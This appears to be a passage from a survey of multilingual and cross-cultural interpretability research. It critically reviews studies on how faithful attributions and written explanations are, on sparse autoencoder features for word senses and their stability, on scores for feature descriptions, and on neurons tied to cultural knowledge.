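Splitting words into smaller pieces can also make an explanation clearer if the pieces match the parts that carry meaning. Turkish often expresses "not" inside the verb, so "gelmedi" (she didn't come) consists of "gel" (come), "me" (not) and "di" (past tense). A separate score for "me" can show whether the negation mattered, which a score for the whole word can't. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) presents heat maps from a model whose tokens follow such word parts, and the high scores fall on negation and other suffixes that carry meaning. These maps are examples, so they are better evidence of plausibility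 than of faithfulness.

### Does splitting make scores less faithful?

Zhao and Aletras compared multilingual BERT with single-language BERT models, and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, with single-language RoBERTa models. They used five attribution methods and 15 tasks, three in each of the five languages above. The multilingual and single-language models had similar accuracy. Zhao and Aletras defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher was better for both, then divided each score by that of a random explanation, so a result of 1 means no better than chance.

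Explanations of XLM-R were generally less faithful than those of the RoBERTa models. In French, average comprehensiveness was 1.51 for RoBERTa and 1.06 for XLM-R, although XLM-R was slightly more accurate. By contrast, explanations of multilingual BERT were generally more faithful than those of the single-language BERT models.

Zhao and Aletras attribute the contrast partly to how often each tokenizer splits words. XLM-R split 26.1% of the English words, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa. Multilingual BERT split 11.1%, compared with 5.9% for English BERT. The more extra pieces a multilingual tokenizer produced per word, the worse its model did on comprehensiveness relative to the single-language model, with a correlation of −0.91.

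That correlation comes from only six points, three languages for each of the two multilingual models. All three points for XLM-R have more extra splitting and lower relative faithfulness than all three for multilingual BERT, so much of the correlation is the difference between the two models. XLM-R is also relatively larger, with at least 2.2 times as many parameters as the RoBERTa models, while multilingual BERT has about 1.5 times as many as its counterparts. Size seems to matter too, because a larger version of XLM-R trailed RoBERTa on sufficiency by 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the smaller version.

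Zhao and Aletras got better evidence by swapping only XLM-R's tokenizer for the French RoBERTa model's and training the modified model on the same French tasks. The table gives comprehensiveness relative to chance.

| Model | Attention weights | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| XLM-R with the French tokenizer | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| XLM-R | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The new tokenizer closed about 60% of the gap for both methods. The researchers made the swap for only one language, which they chose because it had the largest gap, but the swap separates the tokenizer's effect from that of most of the model.

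The result also depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. The gaps largely disappeared when Zhao and Aletras weakened every token in proportion to its score instead of removing a fixed share of them. This makes sense if splitting words mainly affects which tokens rank highest. The top 10% may include "grada" but not "desa" or "ble", so removing that 10% leaves part of the word in place.

### Faithfulness in six languages

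Basu and Chakraborty found that splitting did not predict faithfulness in models that generate text. Their test, ICE, compares the top 20% of tokens with random sets of tokens. Its win rate is the share of random sets that retain less of the prediction than the top tokens do, so chance would give 50%. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. As in their English tests, they either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts.

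Attention weights had win rates from 12.0% to 82.7%, with both extremes in German. The lowest was for a DeepSeek model when words were replaced, and the highest was for Qwen 2.5 when words were deleted, so language alone can't account for the range. The next table shows the win rates under deletion for three of the models. Brackets show how many tokens each model needs per character, relative to English.

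| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8% (1.8×) | 49.1% (2.0×) | 65.4% (8.1×) | 57.5% (10.7×) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% (1.3×) | 39.1% (1.4×) | 44.6% (2.5×) | 49.1% (4.2×) |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% (1.4×) | 65.6% (1.5×) | 53.1% (5.0×) | 60.2% (5.7×) |

GPT-2 splits Hindi into very small pieces, yet its explanations beat random tokens about two thirds of the time. In French, which it splits much less, they lose to random tokens 84% of the time. Across 16 combinations of model and language, including some with a smaller Llama model, the correlation between splitting and how often explanations beat random tokens is about +0.26. If splitting were the main problem, the correlation would be clearly negative. Basu and Chakraborty still think splitting can dilute scores, and call tokenization "one factor among several".

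The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Zhao and Aletras compared models that read the same texts, so a difference between tokenizers could be detected. Basu and Chakraborty compared languages whose texts came from different datasets, and other factors, such as prompt wording and explanation method, had large effects. For English film reviews, rewording the prompt raised GPT-2's win rate for attention weights from 43% to 73%. In Arabic, Mistral's win rate was 72.6% with attention weights and 39.9% with gradients.

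### Comparing a text with its translation

The original French dataset contained film reviews and the German one contained customer comments, so they differed in content as well as language. To control for this, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film reviews into both languages. GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% on the French translations, compared with 15.8% on the original French texts, and 34.1% on the German translations, compared with about 50% on the original German texts. Explanations looked far more faithful in German than in French on the original datasets, but with matched content only a small difference remained, in favour of French.

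The researchers conclude that their results can't be used to rank languages. Language may still matter, since GPT-2's win rate on English film reviews was 60.6%, well above the rates on both translated sets. But the English figure comes from a larger sample, and machine translation can produce odd sentences that lower the win rate.

*Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares explanations of English texts with explanations of their translations. The researchers trained multilingual models on tasks in English and tested them on the same texts in up to 12 other languages. They used Integrated Gradients to score how much each token contributed to a prediction, then measured how well the scores of the English tokens matched those of their translations.

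Their measure treats the scores in each sentence as a quantity of 1 spread over its tokens. It moves the quantity from the English tokens to the translated tokens in the best possible way:

consistency = the largest possible value of Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ × similarity(sᵢ, tⱼ)

Here fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from English token sᵢ to translated token tⱼ, and similarity is the cosine similarity of their vectors. No token can send or receive more than its share.

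Almost every score between English and another language was below 0.5. On the inference task, the highest scores were about 0.35, for Spanish and Chinese, and the score for Arabic was about 0.2. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models give different importance to words with the same meaning. They also found that the models performed better in languages with higher consistency.

The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure rarely reaches 1 even for a perfect match. Suppose an explanation gives "awful" 0.7 and "film" 0.3, and the explanation for the Spanish translation gives "horrible" 0.7 and "película" 0.3. If each word has a similarity of 0.6 to its translation and unrelated words have a similarity of 0.1, consistency is only 0.6. Swapping the two Spanish scores would lower it to 0.4. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested on inference had nearly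 identical scores for each language, such as 0.194 to 0.206 for Arabic. This suggests the scores partly measure how well the word vectors are aligned between languages.

### Explaining in English what someone wrote in another language

A company may want explanations in English whatever language its customers use. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank customer who reports in Hindi that money has left an account but hasn't arrived. A model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, which is a different problem for the support team.

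Banerjee and colleagues varied only the language of the explanation. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were inference, checking a claim against a passage, and classifying hate speech in posts from HateXplain. For each text, the model chose a label, copied one to three passages as evidence and wrote a short explanation. The passages stayed in the language of the text, while the instructions asked for the explanation in either that language or English.

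Comprehensiveness here is the share of texts whose label changes when the researchers mask the cited passages. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when they mask everything else. Higher is better for both. The researchers also measured agreement with human rationales as the overlap between the cited words and the words people had marked or used in their reasons.

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model when the explanation was in English, and 19 of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was for Qwen on fact-checking in Hindi, from 0.58 to 0.10. Accuracy changed by at most 0.01, so the models understood the texts just as well. The table shows the average change for each task when the explanation switched to English.

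| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human rationales | Agreement rose in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 6 of 8 combinations |
| Fact-checking | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 6 of 8 |
| Hate speech | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 4 of 8 |

The language requested for an explanation can affect which evidence the model copies before writing it, because the instruction is in the prompt from the start. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for the explanation before the evidence instead, the results barely changed. They also tried five wordings of each prompt on the inference task. For Qwen in Hindi, switching the explanation to English lowered comprehensiveness by 0.26, while the standard deviation across wordings was about 0.03.

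Sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the two changes together as a shift towards evidence that works as a summary but isn't what the model relied on. Passage length can't easily explain the changes, because both measures would tend to rise or fall with the number of words cited.

Another possible explanation is that the request for English made the model's label harder to change, whichever words were masked. That would also lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency, even if the cited passages were just as good as before. Comparing the cited passages with random passages of the same length, as Basu and Chakraborty did with tokens, would help settle this. Banerjee and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so the consistent pattern in all 24 combinations is strong evidence that the language instruction matters but weaker evidence about why.

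### What an English explanation can leave out

On inference tasks, using English often made explanations resemble human ones more closely but also made them less faithful. For Qwen in Bengali, agreement with human rationales rose from 0.38 to 0.51, while comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. An auditor who judged the explanations by their resemblance to human ones would prefer the English version, even though it was less faithful.

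For hate speech, however, there was often no gain in agreement to offset the loss, and both measures fell in four of the eight combinations. In one example, Llama read a Chinese post that used a slur for a group and said its members were "all trash" and should get out of the city. When the model explained its label in Chinese, it cited the slur and "are all trash". Masking those words changed the label from hate speech to merely offensive, and their overlap with the human rationale was 0.80.

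When the explanation was in English, the model cited "are all trash" and the demand that the group leave, but omitted the slur. The overlap with the human rationale fell to 0.40. The written explanation mentioned hostility towards a group and a demand for its removal, so a moderator reading only the English would not learn that the post contained a slur. When the researchers masked the cited words, leaving the slur in place, the label stayed at hate speech. The two masking tests together suggest that the label depended largely on the slur.

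Banerjee and colleagues also estimate how common such cases are, reporting that for Qwen both measures fell in 51% of hate speech texts and 22% of inference texts. These shares don't fit the averages they report. Comprehensiveness is either 0 or 1 for each text, and in the same breakdown it fell in 69% of the hate speech texts and rose in 13%. The average should therefore have dropped by 0.56, but it dropped by about 0.10. The example shows how an explanation can lose a slur, but this mismatch leaves it unclear how often that happens.

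The experiment also doesn't test text that comes from the cultures concerned. The researchers machine-translated English datasets into the other four languages, so an insult such as the Hindi one about barking dogs could appear only if an English post contained something similar. Two bilingual people per language checked 50 translations and judged that 86% to 92% preserved the meaning. This supports the labels, but the content of the posts is still American. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that English explanations lose slang and culturally specific expressions, and testing this properly would require posts originally written in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali.

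They advise checking explanations in the language of the text and treating English ones as summaries. A moderator who doesn't read Chinese could ask for the Chinese explanation and its cited passages, then have both translated. The translator might soften a slur, but the Chinese explanation could at least have cited it.

### Sarcasm in three varieties of English

Readers can miss a writer's meaning even when they share a language. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) asked two open models to explain 450 sarcastic texts, 150 each in American, Australian and Indian English. For each Australian and Indian text, a co-author from that country wrote a reference explanation. GPT-4o then scored the models' explanations against the references from 0 to 5.

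The table shows the scores of the larger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, under four prompts. The guided questions covered what the author implies, what the author thinks, whether the two match, and what slang or cultural references might be involved.

| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4.70 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Direct request, stating the country | not tested | 3.12 | 2.78 |
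| Allowed to search the web | 4.47 | 2.99 | 3.31 |
| Guided questions | 4.92 | 3.98 | 3.76 |

Telling the model where a text came from helped only a little. Searching the web helped with the Indian texts, where the number of replies saying the model needed more context fell from 43 to 4. In one text, the writer complained that a real court case sounded like a badly written episode of *Crime Patrol*. The model looked up the programme, found that it is a long-running Indian crime series, and gave an explanation close to the human one.

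The guided questions worked best, but they didn't always make up for knowledge the model lacked. One Australian comment reads "Whitlam wanted to shut it down did he not? Nek Minit". The model's explanation was fluent and correctly identified "Nek Minit" as the source of the sarcasm, but it took the phrase to mean "very soon" and concluded that the writer was dismissing the issue as trivial. According to the human explanation, the phrase signals an ironic twist, because Gough Whitlam, a former prime minister, was out of office before he could do anything.

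The gap between American and other texts may not be entirely cultural. The American texts come from a dataset whose examples tend to state the contradiction outright, such as being in seventh heaven over an unpaid bill. The Australian and Indian texts come from Reddit, and the Australian ones are more than twice as long on average. All the texts were sarcastic, so a prompt that made the model more inclined to see sarcasm would also raise its detection score. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a text may have several valid explanations, but they compared each answer with only one. Their scores measure plausibility to a local reader, not faithfulness.

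### When a model's own explanation is faithful

One way to test a written explanation is to have the model act on it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label English film reviews and inference examples. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own label, and the researchers gave the edited text back to the same model to check whether the label changed.

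Small models usually failed and large ones usually succeeded. On film reviews, the success rate averaged 4% for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, and 89% for the largest, with 70 billion. For Qwen it rose from 12% to 87%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The two models in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment fall in between, at 65% to 80% with the basic prompt. Larger models might therefore cite better evidence across languages, but Kalyvas and colleagues tested only English.

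When the model first had to list the words behind its label and then edit only those, its edits matched human rationales more closely in most settings, but its success rate did not consistently improve. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that such edits may follow the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. On the inference task, switching to English explanations similarly produced more human-looking evidence but did not improve faithfulness.

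A successful edit also doesn't prove that the replaced word caused the original label. If a model rewrites "dull" as "engaging" and then labels the review positive, the new word was enough to change the label, but adding strong praise elsewhere might have had the same effect. Requiring small edits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Training may make models' explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations that cite, remove or change a single word. The trained models' explanations were more faithful, even when they could use several words. But when the researchers grouped explanations by the number of words used, only those that list important words improved consistently. This matters for ambiguous text, where the reason for a model's answer often lies in a combination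 of words, such as "beat" and "sick".

Some researchers doubt that erasing words can test written explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a large model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been erased, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the text looks odd. They accept that an unchanged label can count against an explanation when the evidence it cites has been erased, but they want tests to separate reliance on the text from reliance on stored knowledge.

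Stored knowledge could explain part of Banerjee and colleagues' fact-checking results. A model that learned in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt can check that claim without the passage. When the claim, passage and explanation were all in English, masking the evidence changed 27% of Qwen's labels and 20% of Llama's. When all three were in another language, the percentage was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. The models may be better at recalling facts in English.

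The same may apply to the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut this reasoning short or inserted errors into it in several languages and found that models depended on it to varying degrees. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this reasoning is more faithful in languages with fewer resources. If so, a model's reasoning could be most faithful in the languages where its answers are least accurate.

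A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave an observer a model's explanation and measured how much better the observer could predict the model's answers to related inputs. Predictions improved by 11% to 37% on a normalised scale. Explanations from other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that an outsider lacks. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

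This test would suit the Chinese post. A moderator would predict from the English explanation that replacing the slur with "people" makes no difference to the label, since that explanation mentions only the insult and the demand to leave. The Chinese explanation would lead the moderator to expect the label to change. Running the model on the edited post would show which explanation describes the model better, and the moderator wouldn't need to decide which words ought to count as evidence.

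## Word senses and cultural knowledge inside the model

A model's written explanation is a separate piece of text, so it can be fluent and still misdescribe what produced the label. Internal features come from the activity that leads to the answer, and they may also be more useful than tokens when meaning depends on context. "Bank" is the same token in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, so a heat map can only colour it more or less strongly. A sparse autoencoder could show a river feature in the first sentence and a finance feature in the second. Researchers can check whether it does, because dictionaries already list a word's senses. Culture is harder to check because nobody has a comparable list of cultures.

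### Does the feature change when the meaning does?

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders on 1,112 pairs of short texts that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has a different meaning in each text, as in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". In the other half, it has the same meaning in both. The researchers ran GPT-2 small on each text, passed the activity at the shared word through a sparse autoencoder and noted which feature was most active. Ideally, the top feature differs when the meanings differ and stays the same when they match.

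Larger autoencoders were more accurate, until they had about 64 times as many features as the activity has numbers. Autoencoders are trained to rebuild the activity, and the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs do this more accurately than the older ReLU design with the same number of active features. However, they separated the senses less well.

That ranking uses the F1 score, which can be misleading here. An autoencoder whose top feature was the same for every input would match all the same-meaning pairs, and half of its matches would be correct. Its F1 would be 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even though it ignores meaning. Its accuracy would be 50%, which shows the failure more clearly.

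Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that separate senses, using specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Specificity rose from around the sixth layer, and within a layer it was highest for the output of attention. But in their own control, an autoencoder with random activity reached the highest possible specificity because its top feature almost never repeats, which undermines the measure. Attention had high specificity but a low F1, as one would expect if its features were less consistent.

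To see what a feature represents, Minegishi and colleagues checked which words or parts of words it makes more likely. When "space" meant outer space, these included "flight", "gravity" and "shuttle". When it meant the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". When "ball" meant a formal dance, however, the top feature favoured "oons", "istics" and "park". The researchers connect "park" with a social gathering, but the three pieces also complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so this feature seems to track how the word is spelled. They acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

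### Features that follow the word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that words with several senses distort how researchers count neurons with mixed meanings. The usual explanation for such neurons, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than neurons and has to store several in each. A neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside would count as an example, but Ait Hou and Hwa point out that it may just be responding to the word "bank".

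They tested this with 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They compared neuron activity for four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Most similar | Second |
| Different words | Third | Least similar |

In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of a word like "bank" with different meanings produced more similar activity than two synonyms. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

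To express the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between those two conditions by the full range:

lexical share = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A value above zero means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, so the activity increasingly reflects meaning, but sharing a word still matters more.

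Ait Hou and Hwa say the effect isn't simply inherited from the vectors that words receive before any processing, but their check doesn't support this well. They calculated the same ratio for the starting vectors and said in advance that a higher ratio inside the network would be evidence against inheritance. The ratio for the starting vectors was 0.71 to 0.88, and nearly all of GPT-2's range is below that. The simpler account is that the network receives the word's identity and gradually adds context to it.

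Word identity also explains only part of the mixing. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of mixing in GPT-2 for word identity, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons previously counted as mixed no longer were. They call this a conservative estimate because they corrected only for the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that single neurons mix, but 18% to 36% of the features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. Quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder, from about 32,000 to 128,000, barely changed this share. Some of these features may be working correctly, since a feature for singular nouns should respond equally to a river bank and a savings bank. The share alone therefore doesn't show how many features fail to separate senses that they should.

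One feature responded about equally to the different senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label in a public database, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is therefore wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it. Ait Hou and Hwa say the feature encodes word form, but a feature active for so many different words can't identify any of them.

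Neurons that seem insensitive to a word's meaning individually can still encode information about it as a group. On CoarseWSD-20, a set of sentences containing 20 ambiguous words with labelled senses, a classifier that used only GPT-2's "sense-blind" neurons was 83.6% accurate, compared with 88.3% using all neurons and 89.8% using the most sense-selective ones.

Training can encourage an autoencoder to learn separate features for different uses of a word. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised an autoencoder whenever a small second autoencoder could easily rebuild its features from shared parts. An ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 large had one feature for "too". With the penalty, "it was too hot" and "me too" activated separate features. "Let" split into three features, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission.

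Another approach is to analyze passages instead of single tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that is active on "wait" both when a model abandons a plan and in "Please wait by the entrance". They trained autoencoders on the average activity of passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a general concept and not just a fixed wording, compared with 17.2% for an autoencoder trained on single tokens. When the researchers removed the obvious cue words from texts in which a model changes its plan, the passage features still detected 66% of the changes, while the token features detected less than 5%.

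Passage features are probably better for detecting irony, where the evidence is spread over several sentences, than for identifying the sense of a word like "bat". Averaging over a passage discards the position of each word, so the result can't show which word had which sense.

### Splitting the score for "bug"

Another tool, the logit lens, takes activity from inside a model and scores every word in its vocabulary as if the model had to produce its next word from that activity. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, "bug" scores 20.37 points higher than "insect". The score alone can't show which sense of "bug" the activity supports, because the model's output stage uses the same list of weights for the word in both senses, software fault and insect.

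The Sparse Readout Prism trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists of weights and not on the activity. Each word's list becomes a combination of shared features plus a remainder, which divides the word's score into parts:

score = offset + Σᵢ (weight of feature i in the word) × (strength of feature i in the activity) + remainder

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "bug" has a weight of 2 on a software-fault feature and 1.5 on an insect feature. Each feature contributes its weight times its strength in the context. After a sentence about programming, the strengths are 4 and 0.4, so the features contribute 8 and 0.6. After a sentence about gardening, the strengths are 0.5 and 5, so the features contribute 1 and 7.5. The word scores about the same in both contexts (8.6 and 8.5), but most of the score comes from the software-fault feature in the first and the insect feature in the second.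 In the real example about the crash, the feature contributions add up to 20.43, and the remainder is −0.06.

He and colleagues tested this on CoarseWSD-20. For each sense, they used labelled sentences to choose the eight features whose contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned each new sentence the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution. The table shows the accuracy, with every sense weighted equally.

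| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full internal activity | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The Llama result covers only the 13 words that its tokenizer doesn't split. The shuffled-label control shows that the eight features carry real information about the senses, but the last row shows that they lose some of the information in the raw activity. The features therefore have no advantage for predicting senses, but a person can read eight features more easily than thousands of numbers.

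This is the best evidence in these studies that features can explain context better than tokens do. It still depends on sentences already labelled by sense, which won't exist for a new slang use. The remainder matters more in other cases. He and colleagues reconstructed 8,009 differences between word scores in six models. Without the remainder, features gave the right sign and an error below half the true value in 72% to 81% of cases, which was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the strongest simpler method for each model. In about one case in four, the features still gave the wrong sign or an error of at least half the true value.

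### Retraining the autoencoder

An explanation built on features also depends on the autoencoder that produced them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting values. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, and they counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

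On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Almost 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in those of 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the rebuilt activity and to GPT-2's next-word predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they were active.

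This is fairly good news for explanations of meaning, but unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A regional or slang sense is rare in most training text, so its feature might be among the less reliable ones, though Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test features for word senses.

The directions of unstable features took up fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the main directions in one run described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. Two autoencoders can cover the same region of activity but divide it into different features. Similarly, two people can locate every point on a flat map even if one measures distance north and east and the other uses axes turned at an angle.

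Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They created 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in the same plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though real features may be unstable for other reasons too. It also suggests that an explanation naming a group of related features should survive retraining better than one naming a single feature.

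The share of unstable features depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Fewer than 1% of the older ReLU design's features were unstable, but it rebuilt only 83% to 86% of the variation in the activity, compared with 89% for the main TopK design. ReLU also did best on word senses in Minegishi and colleagues' test. More training lowered the TopK design's unstable share, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

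Sparse autoencoders trained on less data have far fewer reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched a reference feature. The share was 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28% to 47%. In one loosely matched pair, the automatic description of the smaller run's feature mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while that of the reference feature mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

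The Sparse Readout Prism depends on its training run too. He et al. trained it several times on Qwen3.5-2B and looked at the groups of related words it found for comparisons such as "bug" against "insect". A new run recovered 72% to 75% of the words that two earlier runs had agreed on. A simpler method that takes the nearest words recovered 43% to 49%.

### How reliable are the descriptions?

Most people see a feature's description and not its direction. One language model usually writes the description from texts on which the feature is active. A second model then uses it to predict when the feature will be active on new texts, and the success of those predictions is the score. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far the score depends on arbitrary choices along the way. They compared four scores:

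- Simulation asks the second model to predict the feature's activity token by token.
- Detection asks it to pick out the passages on which the feature is active.
- Fuzzing asks it whether the marked words in a passage are the right ones.
- Purity measures whether strong activity occurs only with the described concept.

The table gives their results for Apertus-8B. A value of 1 means that score differences reflect lasting differences between features. A value around 0 means that changing that one choice almost completely changes the ranking of features.

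| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of example texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Collection that the texts come from | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description barely changes three of the four scores, as one would want. Drawing a new sample of texts from the same collection matters a great deal. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The effect of switching to a different collection is harder to judge, because a feature may really be specific to Wikipedia or to computer code.

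The design of the autoencoder accounted for very little of the variation. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, it accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores, while the sample of texts accounted for 59%. Average scores hid this variation because they stayed fairly steady. The wording of the descriptions also stayed similar while their scores changed, so readers can't detect the variation from the descriptions alone.

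These results weaken the evidence for Levinson's penalty, which raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Levinson's version of fuzzing differs in its details but is the same kind of test. The scores for "too" also fell, from 0.73 for the original feature, which mixed both senses, to 0.68 and 0.17 for the two that replaced it. Separating the senses may still be right, because a description can predict when a feature is active just by naming the word.

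A high score for a feature's description doesn't show that there is anything to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the descriptions still scored well, though the features were almost never stable. Anyone using a finance feature to explain how a model reads "bank" should therefore test it on a few sentences about rivers, because neither the label nor its score shows that the feature is inactive there.

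### Finding culture neurons

Labelled examples exist for word senses, but researchers who want to find where a model stores cultural knowledge have to decide what counts as a culture before they can look for neurons that respond to it.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use activation statistics. They collected 85.2 million tokens about six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers, social norms and poetry. Each culture is tied to one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. For each neuron, they measured the share of each culture's tokens on which it is active, rescaled the six shares to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

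entropy = −Σₘ qₘ × ln(qₘ)

where qₘ is the rescaled share for culture m. A neuron active equally often in all six has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. One that is active on 30% of the tokens in the Persian collection and 2% in each of the others has rescaled shares of 0.75 and five times 0.05, and its entropy is 0.96. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy count as culture-specific.

Many of these culture neurons may respond to a language rather than a culture, so Namazifard and Galke repeated the calculation on Wikipedia articles in the six languages and excluded the neurons specific to the matching language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, mostly in the upper layers. Switching off the remaining neurons made the model worse at predicting text from the matching collection and had little effect on the other collections. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching them off had about 76% of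 the effect of switching off all the culture neurons. Switching off random neurons did almost nothing.

The subtraction doesn't isolate culture completely. The culture collections contain poems, dialect and statements of opinion, which Wikipedia mostly lacks. A neuron that responds to informal Danish would therefore remain after the subtraction, whatever the text is about. Namazifard and Galke report that no neuron was specific to all six cultures, and they conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. But the method makes it almost certain that no such neuron will be found, because it starts by removing neurons with high entropy, including those active in all six cultures.

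Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object to using activation statistics to find neurons tied to culture. Counting how often a neuron is active over a whole text suits language better, because every word of a Korean sentence is Korean, while cultural content need not show in every token. In "At Chuseok the family visited their grandparents' graves", only "Chuseok", the name of a harvest festival, points directly to Korea. The count also treats negative activity as no activity, although negative activity can carry information.

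Their alternative asks which neurons help the model answer questions about a culture:

score = neuron's activity × ∂P(correct answer)/∂(neuron's activity)

This score estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were switched off. The researchers take the highest score over all the tokens, so one revealing word is enough to give the neuron a high score.

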